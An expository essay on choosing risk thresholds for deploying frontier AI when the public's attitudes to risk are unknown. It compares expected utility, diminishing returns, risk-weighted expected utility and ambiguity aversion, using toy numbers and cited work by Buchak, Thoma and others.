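# Setting AI deployment risk thresholds for populations whose risk attitudes are unknown

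## What a risk threshold decides, and for whom

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm at which a developer or regulator allows a system to be deployed. Regulators of dangerous technologies have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

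The most capable AI systems raise the same question, but with much worse data. Before a release, the developer has some estimate of how likely the system is to cause grave harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. The estimate is never zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Most of the people who would suffer the harm have no part in that decision. Even among those with the same beliefs about the system, some would accept a small chance of disaster for a large benefit and others would not.

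Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated its catastrophic risks in words in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". In August it raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic repeated the new rating in the system card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It may have been right to keep releasing models after the rating rose, but an outsider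 cannot tell from the words alone how high the rating could go before the company would stop releasing them.

### A 10% threshold

In a toy version of the choice, life without the system is worth 90, life with it is worth 100 if all goes well, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Holding the system back gives 90 for certain. If x is the probability that deployment ends in catastrophe, deploying the system gives 100 with probability 1 − x and 0 with probability x.

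The textbook way to compare the two is by expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For deployment that sum is (1 − x)·100 + x·0, and the second term vanishes. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore deploys if

(1 − x)·100 ≥ 90, that is, if x ≤ 10%.

The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which deploying and not deploying are equally good under a given decision rule. Here, under expected utility, it is exactly 10%. A different rule can give a different break-even probability for the same three values. A risk threshold is a policy, and a regulator may have reasons to set it below the calculated break-even probability. For example, a regulator who accepts the 10% figure but distrusts developers' estimates might allow deployment only when the estimated probability is below 2%. If the estimates are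 trustworthy and the rule is expected utility, the threshold is 10%.

Ten percent is a startling figure for a catastrophe, but it follows from the values in this example and is not a finding about real AI. For an expected-utility maximiser, the break-even probability is the gain from a good outcome divided by the difference between the best and worst outcomes, here (100 − 90)/(100 − 0). Only the relative size of those differences matters, so adding 50 to all three values, or doubling them, changes nothing. The 0 therefore marks the bottom of the scale and does not mean that a catastrophe does no harm.

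The example assumes that life without the system is safe. If the world already faced a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, holding back would be worth only 85.5, and an expected-utility maximiser would deploy at any total risk up to 14.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points above the background risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to state thresholds as the increase in risk a system causes wherever AI adds to an existing danger. The example also covers only one decision. If ten developers each released a system with an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65%. A threshold's number means little unless the harm, period and scope are stated.

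### What goes into the number

Applying a risk threshold involves four things: the estimated probability of harm, the value of the benefits, the value of what could be lost, and the attitude to risk. The last three determine the threshold, and the decision-maker compares the estimated probability with it. People who argue about whether a system is "safe enough" are often arguing about different items on this list.

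Disputes about the estimate are the easiest to recognise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Estimates can also vary widely within one organisation. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report put the risk of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons at about 1 in 50 per decade at the high end, with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low. Even if everyone knew the true figure, they would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

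The break-even risk depends on the size of the benefits. If the value of life without the system rises from 90 to 99, the system adds one point instead of ten, and the break-even drops from 10% to 1%. Someone who expects life with the system to be no better than life without it has a break-even of zero, even if they are not especially cautious. Reasonable people will differ widely on the benefits, which are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in shipping estimated benefits from company revenues, a method that would miss much of what a fundamental scientific advance is worth. Anthropic's February case rested on what the company could do by staying at the frontier, such as making safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and informing governments about risks. Mowshowitz responded to the August version that the company "cannot be objective about this", an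 objection to letting Anthropic estimate the value of life with the system.

A larger possible loss lowers the break-even. If the catastrophe is worth −100 rather than 0, the break-even falls to 5%, and at −900 it is 1%. Much of the disagreement about extinction is about the size of this loss, since a person who counts the lives of all future generations will assign extinction a far lower value than a person who counts only those now alive.

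Risk attitude is how far a person will accept worse possible outcomes in exchange for better ones, given how much each outcome is worth to them and how likely it is. Two people might both value life without the system at 90, a successful deployment at 100 and losing everything at 0, and agree that deployment carries a 5% chance of losing everything. One computes an expected utility of 95, which beats 90, and deploys. The other objects that a 1-in-20 chance of losing everything is too great a risk to take for ten extra points on a life that is already good. More evidence about the system won't bring them together, because they already agree on the facts and on what each outcome is worth.

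This last ingredient is easy to overlook among the others. Koessler and colleagues list the value judgements behind a threshold as the weighing of harms against benefits, the allowance for the cost of precautions, and the treatment of uncertainty. Under uncertainty, they say, a more risk-averse threshold should be lower, to leave a margin of safety. This advice mixes aversion to risk with caution about the estimate itself. A margin of safety protects against a mistaken estimate, so it is a response to ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Better measurement would shrink that margin, but it would not change the position of the second person in the example, because she has no doubts about the 5%.

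Ranking options by "expected" damages still means adopting an attitude to risk, because it treats risk neutrality as the right attitude among several. Expected damages are the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. Anthropic describes this calculation when explaining how it chooses which threats to prioritise, though it adds that it often reasons less formally.

### Two treatments

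A medical example isolates the attitude to risk more cleanly than an AI example can. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks the reader to choose between two treatments for a life-threatening condition. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years, and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. Neither affects quality of life, and the patient values each remaining year equally.

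The expected loss is 2 years under Treatment 1 and 1.8 under Treatment 2, so a risk-neutral patient takes Treatment 2. Her break-even probability is 2/18, or about 11%, slightly above the actual risk of 10%. Many people would nevertheless take Treatment 1 to avoid the chance of losing 18 years. Thoma stipulates that the patient does not doubt the 10% figure or value some years more than others, which rules out the usual explanations for that choice. Intuitively, both choices are rational. If they are, the probabilities and values of outcomes are not enough to determine what a person should do.

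One way to resist is to defend expected utility by putting the caution into the values. In the deployment example, a person who refuses any risk above 3% behaves just like an expected-utility maximiser who rates life without the system at 97, so one could use 97 and keep the standard rule. Thoma allows that this works for cases like the two treatments, but the number no longer measures how good the outcome is, since part of it now reflects how the person feels about gambles. That is a problem for someone setting a threshold on other people's behalf, because evidence about how well people live can help show whether 90 is the right figure for life without the system, but not whether they ought to gamble.

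Measurement can introduce the same mixture. Health economists sometimes value a state of health by the "standard gamble", asking what risk of death a person would run to escape it. Suppose a researcher obtained the 90 this way, by asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept for life with the system. A person's answer of 10% would give a value of 90 by construction, and the formula would then return 10% as her threshold. As Thoma observes, the method measures value accurately only if people are risk-neutral. The values 90, 100 and 0 must therefore represent what the outcomes are worth apart from any gamble.

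The other objection is that the two patients are not both rational. Some philosophers hold that a rational person must be risk-neutral about value. If they are right, the patient who picks Treatment 1 for the stated reasons has made a mistake, and the expected-utility threshold of 10% is the only defensible one in the deployment example. Decision theorists have not settled this question, and several have developed formal rules that give separate weight to caution. But even if the strict view is correct, actual people are not risk-neutral, and a developer who adopted the 10% threshold would still have to justify imposing on them a gamble that they would refuse.

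### Whose attitude, and why nobody knows it

People can't each choose their own exposure to a catastrophe that strikes everyone, the way a patient can choose her own treatment. In its framework for managing catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is a sensible aim for a company whose mistakes would harm outsiders, but people differ in their attitudes to risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set thresholds for harms to third parties. That is a good reason to let regulators decide, but they don't know the population's risk attitudes either.

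Thoma mostly considers a single patient whose risk attitude the decision-maker knows. AI deployment affects billions of people, whose risk attitudes are unknown in at least three senses that call for different responses.

Sometimes a population's risk attitudes are unknown because nobody has measured them. People have attitudes, or would form them if someone put the choice to them clearly. Asking would partly fix the problem, and a decision-maker who wants to defer to the people affected can fairly be expected to ask first. It is still unclear how to act before the answers come in, and whether answers about medical treatment or money are any evidence of people's attitudes toward a catastrophe.

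Sometimes the spread of risk attitudes in a population is known, but not which person holds which attitude. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) summarises the evidence as showing that most people are at least moderately risk-averse, with considerable diversity between individuals. This is a serious problem for a doctor with an unconscious patient, who cannot tell from the spread whether this patient is one of the cautious ones. It matters much less for a regulator with one system and one public. Suppose the system carries a risk of 5%, and 60 people in every 100 would accept a risk of up to 3% while the other 40 would accept up to 12%. Knowing who is in which group would not help the regulator, since either everyone is exposed to the 5% risk or nobody is. Some proposals need only the spread. Thoma, for example, cites Scharding's suggestion that a public risk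 is justifiable if the average attitude in the population would accept it. Whether an average, a majority or the most cautious members should prevail is an open question that more data will not answer.

The threshold also affects people who do not exist yet. Future generations would lose everything in a catastrophe that ended humanity, but no survey can reach them, and there is probably no fact yet about what their attitudes to risk are. Deployment may also shape those attitudes. People who grow up with a powerful AI system could well feel differently about its risks from people who grow up in a world where people refused to build it, and the decision affects which of the two groups comes to exist. A regulator can assume that future people's attitudes will resemble those of people alive now, or can look for a principle that does not depend on anyone's actual attitudes.

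## How the model of risk attitude changes the threshold

Anyone who adopts an attitude to risk on the public's behalf also has to put it into numbers, which can be done in more than one way. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. The two main models of caution correspond to Alice's and Bob's reasons, and they can give different thresholds.

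### Diminishing returns

Alice fits comfortably within expected utility. The second $50 is worth much less to her than the first, so a chance of winning it cannot make up for an equal chance of losing the first. Economists often express this kind of caution as constant relative risk aversion, which *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) counts among the most commonly used specifications in both theory and practice. A person who has an amount w of some good gets the utility

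u(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln(w) when γ = 1.

The parameter γ sets how quickly returns diminish. At γ = 0 they do not diminish, and a higher γ means more caution. The aversion is "relative" because stakes matter only as a proportion of income. Someone who refuses to stake half her income at given odds would still refuse if she were ten times as rich.

To use this in the deployment example, read 90, 100 and 0 for the moment as amounts of a good, such as income per person, and not as what those amounts are worth. For γ below 1, the utility of 0 is 0, and deploying is at least as good as holding back if

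(1 − x)·100^(1 − γ) ≥ 90^(1 − γ), that is, if x ≤ 1 − (90/100)^(1 − γ).

The break-even probability is 10% at γ = 0, 5.1% at γ = 0.5 and 1% at γ = 0.9. It reaches zero at γ = 1, because the utility of having nothing is then minus infinity and no benefit can justify any chance of it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which examines how language models play a game with a collective risk, analyzes a choice with the same structure, between a certain 20 and a gamble that yields either 40 or 0. If the risk of getting 0 is 10%, the gamble is worth 36 on average, but a player with a γ of 0.85 or more would take the 20. A player with a γ of 1 or more would take it at any positive risk.

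That is hard to accept as a guide to policy. Economists routinely use γ = 1 and don't consider it unusually cautious, but a person who followed it strictly and counted death as zero could never cross a road. The problem is the formula's behavior near zero, and *Risk Aversion Reversals* applies the formula only to amounts safely above zero. If a catastrophe leaves people with 10 instead of nothing, the break-even is 4.6% for γ = 1 and 1.2% for γ = 2. If it leaves them with 1, the figures are 2.3% and 0.1%. So for γ = 2, whether the world loses 90% or 99% of its income changes the threshold by a factor of eleven. For extinction, it isn't even clear what the remaining income would mean. A modeller can avoid this problem by giving extinction its own finite value. The economist Charles Jones does this, which is why he can find that γ = 1 sometimes justifies a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, while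 a γ of 2 or more gives very different results.

Diminishing returns also can't explain Bob's caution. The original example required 90, 100 and 0 to measure what the outcomes are worth, so these values already reflect that the last dollar matters less than the first, and any remaining caution must have another source.

### Weighting the chances

Under Buchak's own rule, risk-weighted expected utility, Bob can value the outcomes exactly as a risk-neutral person does and still be cautious. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) explains the rule with a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (worth 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7).

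The usual way to evaluate the start-up is to multiply each value by its probability. Buchak instead starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. The new employee is sure of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. If she weights each improvement by its probability, the sum is 1 + 0.8·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.01·1 = 4.01, the ordinary expected utility. But she may also care less about improvements that she is unlikely to get, and then she gives each of them a smaller weight. In general, for outcomes ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ,

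REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better. The risk function, r(p), is the weight that a person gives to a benefit she obtains with probability p. Buchak leaves its shape largely to the individual. An impossible benefit must get no weight and a certain one full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and a better chance of a benefit must never count for less than a worse one.

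| Improvement | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 3 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Next 2 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Last 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| **Value of the start-up** | | **4.01** | **3.10** | **4.88** |

The risk-neutral person narrowly prefers the start-up job. The risk-avoidant person with r(p) = p² stays where she is, and the risk-inclined person with r(p) = √p clearly prefers to leave. All three agree on what the four careers are worth and how likely each one is.

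Squaring the probability is a large adjustment. Someone with r(p) = p² gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she will turn down a coin flip in which she loses $100 or wins $299.

Deployment has only one possible improvement, from 0 to 100, and its probability is 1 − x. The risk-weighted value of deploying is therefore r(1 − x)·100. For risk functions of the form r(p) = p^k, where k is above 1 for risk-avoidant people and below 1 for risk-inclined ones, deploying is acceptable if

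(1 − x)^k·100 ≥ 90, that is, if x ≤ 1 − (90/100)^(1/k).

The break-even is 19% for k = ½, 10% for k = 1, 5.1% for k = 2 and 3.5% for k = 3. When the benefit is small compared with what people could lose, the break-even is roughly the expected-utility threshold divided by k. If life without the system were worth 99 instead of 90, the break-even would be 1% for a neutral person, about 0.5% for k = 2 and about 0.33% for k = 3.

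In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) gives what she calls a very speculative estimate of how cautious a person can reasonably be. She thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit and far more cautious than most people are. That weighting corresponds to a k of about 2.6 and a break-even of 4% in the deployment example. If she is roughly right, the break-even ranges from 10% for risk neutrality down to 4% for the most cautious reasonable attitude. This is a real difference, though perhaps a smaller one than heated arguments about precaution suggest.

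The 5.1% for k = 2 exactly matches the figure for diminishing returns with γ = 0.5. When an option offers one good outcome and otherwise 0, a person with risk function p^k makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with γ = 1 − 1/k. A survey that asked only what chance of total catastrophe people would accept therefore could not distinguish Alice from Bob.

The two models would give different thresholds for a disaster that destroys only part of what people have. Suppose the worst outcome is 50 instead of 0. A neutral person now accepts a risk of up to 20%. Someone with γ = 0.5 accepts up to 17.5%, which is almost neutral, because returns hardly diminish over so short a range. Someone with r(p) = p² accepts only up to 10.6%, still about half the neutral figure. A regulator who knew only the risk of extinction that people would accept would therefore set the threshold for a severe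 but survivable accident much too high or too low if she picked the wrong model.

### When holding back is also dangerous

As k rises, the break-even falls towards zero. The limit is maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is 90 for holding back and 0 for deploying, so maximin rules out deploying at any positive risk. This result depends on the assumption that life without the system is perfectly safe.

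Let q be the probability that the same catastrophe happens anyway if nobody deploys the system, and let x be the total probability of catastrophe if somebody does. The risk-weighted value of holding back is now (1 − q)^k·90, and deploying is acceptable if

x ≤ 1 − (1 − q)·(90/100)^(1/k).

| Attitude | Break-even with no background risk | Break-even with a 3% background risk | Risk the system may add to the 3% |
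|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 19% | 21.4% | 18.4 points |
| r(p) = p | 10% | 12.7% | 9.7 points |
| r(p) = p² | 5.1% | 8% | 5 points |
| r(p) = p³ | 3.5% | 6.3% | 3.3 points |
| Maximin | 0% | none | undefined |

For a person with r(p) = p², a background risk of 3% raises the threshold for total risk from 5.1% to about 8%, but it does not make her more willing to take risks. She faces three of those eight percentage points anyway, and the system may add slightly less than the 5.1 percentage points allowed without background risk.

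This steadiness is a feature of the power functions, and real people may not share it. Someone might multiply the probability of any uncertain benefit by 0.95. In a safe world, she accepts a risk of up to 5.3%, almost the same as the person with r(p) = p². With a background risk of 3%, neither option is certain, so her discount applies to both and cancels out. She then accepts a total risk of up to 12.7%, as a neutral person would. Her risk function jumps at certainty, but Buchak doesn't clearly rule this out, saying only that a risk function should "perhaps" be continuous. If many people think like this, a survey that offers them a completely safe alternative will make them look much more cautious than they would be about AI in a world that already faces nuclear war and pandemics.

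Buchak's climate paper works through a case with the same structure. Drastic warming has a 1% chance if emissions are limited and a 5% chance if they aren't. It gives future people a utility of −10,000, and otherwise they get 500 without limits and 0 with them. The expected utility is −25 without limits and −100 with them, so a neutral person opposes limits. Buchak points out that a person with r(p) = p^2.5 favours them. By the formula above, the neutral person accepts a total risk of up to 5.7%, just over the actual 5%, and the risk-avoidant person accepts only 2.9%. Much less caution would be enough to reverse the choice (any k above about 1.2), because the neutral person finds the two policies almost equally good.

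If catastrophe is possible with or without the system, the worst outcome is 0 under both options, so maximin doesn't rank them, even if the system would cut the risk from 3% to 1% and also make life better. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains the problem using the idea behind Buchak's theory that an improvement in any possible outcome should count for something. Maximin conflicts with this idea because it ignores every improvement except to the worst outcome. Buchak calls maximin unreasonable for much the same reason.

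Easwaran's repair gives the worst outcome infinite weight and keeps positive weights on the others. One of his candidate functions is −ln(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. In a perfectly safe world, a person who uses it refuses any risk of catastrophe, just as maximin requires. If the background risk q is 3%, the infinite terms cancel when she compares the two options. She is still extremely cautious, but she will deploy a system that makes the world safer, or one that raises the total risk to no more than q^0.9 (4.3%).

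The background risk needs a time period, since a small annual risk adds up. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that if the annual risk of extinction never falls below some positive level, humanity will eventually die out, so at some point it is better to deploy even a very dangerous system that would end the risk than to keep waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People who think humanity is in little danger without superintelligence will put q near zero. They disagree with Bostrom about the background risk, but may share his attitude to risk.

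### Uncertain probabilities

So far we have assumed that everyone knows x, the probability of catastrophe. Nobody knows it for advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe, so each estimate is one person's subjective judgement. Suppose the credible estimates for a system range from 1% to 8%.

Many people dislike this kind of uncertainty in itself. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) illustrates this with two coins. One is symmetrical and has come up heads in half of a great many tosses. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Heads on the next toss seems equally likely with either coin, but an ambiguity-averse person will pay more for a bet on the coin she knows is fair. Experimenters have found this preference in groups including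 students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

A decision rule can account for ambiguity aversion by evaluating deployment under each credible estimate and giving the most pessimistic result extra weight. A maximally averse person considers only the worst case, here 8%. A person who doesn't mind ambiguity, and has no reason to favour either end of the range, can use the midpoint of 4.5%.

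| Attitude | Break-even | Decision on the midpoint, 4.5% | Decision on the worst case, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 19% | deploy | deploy |
| r(p) = p | 10% | deploy | deploy |
| r(p) = p² | 5.1% | deploy | hold back |
| r(p) = p³ | 3.5% | hold back | hold back |

In this example, ambiguity aversion changes the decision only for moderately cautious people, those with k between about 1.3 and 2.3. A risk-neutral person would deploy even if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and someone with r(p) = p³ is already unwilling to deploy at the midpoint. People in the middle group can decide against deployment without being completely pessimistic. For example, someone with r(p) = p² who considers only the two extreme estimates will hold back once the 8% estimate has more than 60% of the weight.

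Stefánsson regards ambiguity aversion as a form of risk aversion, whereas *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* treats the two as separate grounds for paying special attention to the worst case. Either way, better tests can remove only the ambiguity. If they narrowed the range to between 2% and 3%, everybody in the table would deploy, but if they settled on exactly 6%, the neutral person and the person with r(p) = p² would still disagree.

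A regulator can also easily be cautious twice without noticing. Suppose she lowers the threshold from 10% to 5.1% because the public is risk-avoidant, and then compares it with the worst-case estimate of a system's risk instead of the midpoint. If worst cases usually exceed midpoints by as much as they do here, she will block any system with a midpoint above 2.9%. She may want both layers of protection, but she should choose the second one deliberately.

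Going from risk neutrality to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution divides the threshold by 2.5, but the risk estimates in this example differ by a factor of 8, and Anthropic's August estimates for novel biological weapons differed by a factor of 400. On those numbers, a regulator with a limited budget should usually spend it on better estimates of the risk before surveys of risk attitudes.

The comparison has two important exceptions. First, when the estimates agree on a figure between 4% and 10%, attitude determines the decision and more precision is useless. Second, the comparison assumes that attitudes stay within Buchak's limit. Someone with a γ of 1 or more who believes that a catastrophe would leave nothing, or someone who follows maximin in a safe world, will refuse whether the risk is 8%, 1% or one in a million, so the estimate hardly matters to them.

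### Should anyone depart from expected utility?

The best-known evidence in favour is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Buchak presents them as follows. The first choice is between

- a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing; and
- an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people take the chance of $5 million, since the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. The second choice is between

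- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing; and
- $1 million for certain.

Here most people take the certain million. Each answer seems sensible, but no expected-utility maximiser can give both. If receiving nothing has utility 0, the first answer means that 0.10·u($5m) is greater than 0.11·u($1m). The second means that u($1m) is greater than 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m), and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11·u($1m) greater than 0.10·u($5m), which contradicts the first. Adjusting γ doesn't help, because the contradiction holds for any utility values. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both answers. With r(p) = p², and with $1 million worth 1 and $5 million worth 2, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121. In the second pair, the gamble scores 0.9901 and the certain million scores 1,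 so the higher score in each pair goes to the option most people choose.

The same pattern can arise in deployment, for example with a system that has an 89% chance of changing nothing, a 10% chance of making life far better and a 1% chance of ruining everything. If the world is otherwise safe, someone with Allais's preferences would hold the system back. She would deploy it if the world were doomed in those 89% of cases with or without it, although the system's effects and their probabilities are the same. Her defenders will say that she is right to protect a safe world more carefully than a doomed one. These two choices together violate expected utility theory. Under one of its axioms, the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect the choice between them.

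Buchak also draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Many people would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. If diminishing returns are the only explanation, a person who would refuse that bet however rich she was must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all. Almost nobody would refuse all such bets. Estimating γ from small laboratory bets and then applying it to catastrophes would therefore give absurdly cautious results.

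Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people who violate the principle can end up with a plan that does worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world. Allais's second choice is an example. Suppose that a woman with r(p) = p² has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million, and that otherwise she may choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At the outset she wants to take the safe million if the choice arises, because that guarantees her $1 million. But she knows that once the choice arises she will prefer the gamble, which will then be worth about 1.65 to her, compared with 1 for the million. So she pays a small fee in advance to have the gamble withdrawn, and ends up with $1 million minus the fee whatever happens. She could have had the full million by leaving the gamble on offer and turning it down. If she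 can trust herself to stick to that plan, she can avoid the fee, but if the choice arises she will have to turn down a gamble she then prefers.

Replying to Briggs and another critic, Richard Pettigrew, Buchak maintains that risk-weighted maximisers are rational but concedes that the criticisms reveal some drawbacks. Pettigrew argues that expected utility can capture their preferences after all. One way to try this is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than just ending up with nothing. This has some merit for AI, since people may well think a catastrophe somebody chose to risk is worse than one nobody could have prevented. If they rate the chosen catastrophe at −20 instead of 0, the expected-utility threshold falls from 10% to 8.3%. But if the values are adjusted to fit every cautious choice, they stop being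 evidence of how good or bad the outcomes are.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also describes two theories in between. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley let people assign value to chances as well as to outcomes, and Paul Weirich lets them count an option's riskiness as bad in itself. On Weirich's approach, a person for whom the riskiness of deployment takes 3 points off its value would have a threshold of 7%. Weirich rules out a liking for risk, so his theory can't produce the risk-inclined person's threshold of 19%.

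The objection that affects a threshold most directly is that the theory's answer depends on how finely outcomes are described. Johanna Thoma notes in the same article that she and Jonathan Weisberg have questioned whether Buchak's theory can accommodate preferences like Allais's. Someone who receives a "certain" million may still fall ill or lose the money, and the appeal of certainty fades once the description includes those possibilities. An expected-utility maximiser can replace a range of outcomes with its average and get the same answer, but a risk-weighted maximiser can't. Suppose that life without the system, so far valued at a flat 90, is really an even chance of 80 or 100. To a person with r(p) = p² it is now worth only 85, and her threshold for deployment rises from 5.1% to 7.8%. If a successful deployment is equally uncertain, with an even chance of 90 or 110, the threshold falls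 back to 5.4%. A developer who described the troubles of a world without AI in detail, but summarised the benefits of deployment as a single number, could raise the threshold by half without changing any of the averages.

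## Choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown

A regulator who has settled on a model of caution still has to choose a number for the degree of caution. In the deployment example, moving from risk neutrality to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution lowers the threshold from 10% to 4%. Philosophers have mostly studied this choice in a simpler setting, where one person decides for another (the patient), who will bear the risk. This setting leaves out disagreements within a group, but the choice is still hard.

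### Three positions

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* sorts the possible answers into three kinds:

- **Permissive:** the chooser may use any rational attitude to risk, including her own.
- **Required:** the chooser must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever she or the patient would prefer.
- **Deferential:** the chooser must use the patient's own attitude, or her best guess at it after making a reasonable effort to find out.

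Of the two treatments described earlier, one carries a certain loss of 2 years of life and the other a 10% chance of losing 18. If the patient is known to be cautious, a deferential doctor chooses the certain loss for her. A doctor who must be risk-neutral chooses the gamble, and on the permissive view either treatment is acceptable.

There are two main arguments for deferring to a patient's attitude to risk. The first is that if her attitude helps determine which gambles are good for her, a doctor who wants to serve her interests has to follow it. The second is based on her autonomy. Julian Jonker argues that respect for autonomy requires deference, and Lisa Hecht argues that overriding a patient's attitude would be objectionably paternalistic. Thoma finds the autonomy argument most plausible when the doctor stands in for a patient who would normally decide for herself. A regulator isn't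 in that position, since no individual member of the public could have decided whether to release an AI system. The closest argument that applies to a regulator is that a liberal state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and perhaps also between their attitudes to risk.

The permissive view draws on the responsibility that choosers feel. Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, discusses a finding by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi that obstetricians perform unscheduled caesareans more often on women who are not doctors than on women who are. His charitable explanation is that an obstetrician may accept the risk of waiting for herself but not for somebody else, because a good person finds it harder to lose a gamble with other people's welfare than with her own. When the patient is a doctor, the obstetrician carries out the patient's own decision.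 Bovens concedes that the gap disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, so money may explain it better. His moral claim, which doesn't depend on the data, is that a chooser may reasonably add some caution of her own, even if she knows that a rational and well-informed patient would take the risk.

But if the chooser may pick the risk attitude, Thoma sees no reason why the chooser may only pick a more cautious one. An AI developer could equally say that it refuses to be responsible for people missing a cure. This makes the permissive view a poor basis for deployment decisions, because a company that profits from releasing a system could choose a bold attitude on everyone's behalf.

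Thoma thinks the case for deference depends on what risk attitudes are. Suppose a doctor gives the gamble to a cautious patient, and she is lucky and loses no years. If the patient cares only about years of life, she got everything she wanted, even though she wouldn't have chosen the gamble. If avoiding a 10% chance of losing 18 years also matters to her in itself, the doctor deprived her of something she valued, and the usual reasons for respecting people's values apply to their risk attitudes too.

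If risk attitudes are only a means to other ends, the reasons to defer to them are much weaker. Thoma compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend could ignore without disrespect. Risk attitudes may matter more if they are part of a person's character, though even then a cautious person might be happy for somebody bolder to act for her. Buchak treats risk attitudes as means, which makes her call for deference harder to defend. People probably have attitudes of both kinds, and Thoma warns that they will be difficult to tell apart. Many people would no doubt be angry to learn that a company had gambled with their lives and won, but they might be objecting to the lack of consent rather than the odds.

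### The Risk Principle

A deferential chooser who doesn't know the patient's risk attitude has to guess. Buchak thinks the chooser should take the safer option instead. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. You can apply heat or ice. The results below are Buchak's, with illustrative values added.

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
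|---|---|---|
| Heat | relief (10) | intense pain (0) |
| Ice | moderate pain (3) | mild pain (5) |

On these values, heat is worth 5 to a risk-neutral person and ice is worth 4. A reasonable person could choose either for himself. Buchak's intuition is that you should still give your acquaintance ice, whatever you would want for your own shoulder, because you can't be sure he would take the risk. If you chose heat, he could criticise you even if it worked, and even if he would have chosen it himself.

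She generalises this into the Risk Principle: when choosing for another person, we should use his attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as if he had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She then uses this rule about one person to rank distributions of welfare across a society.

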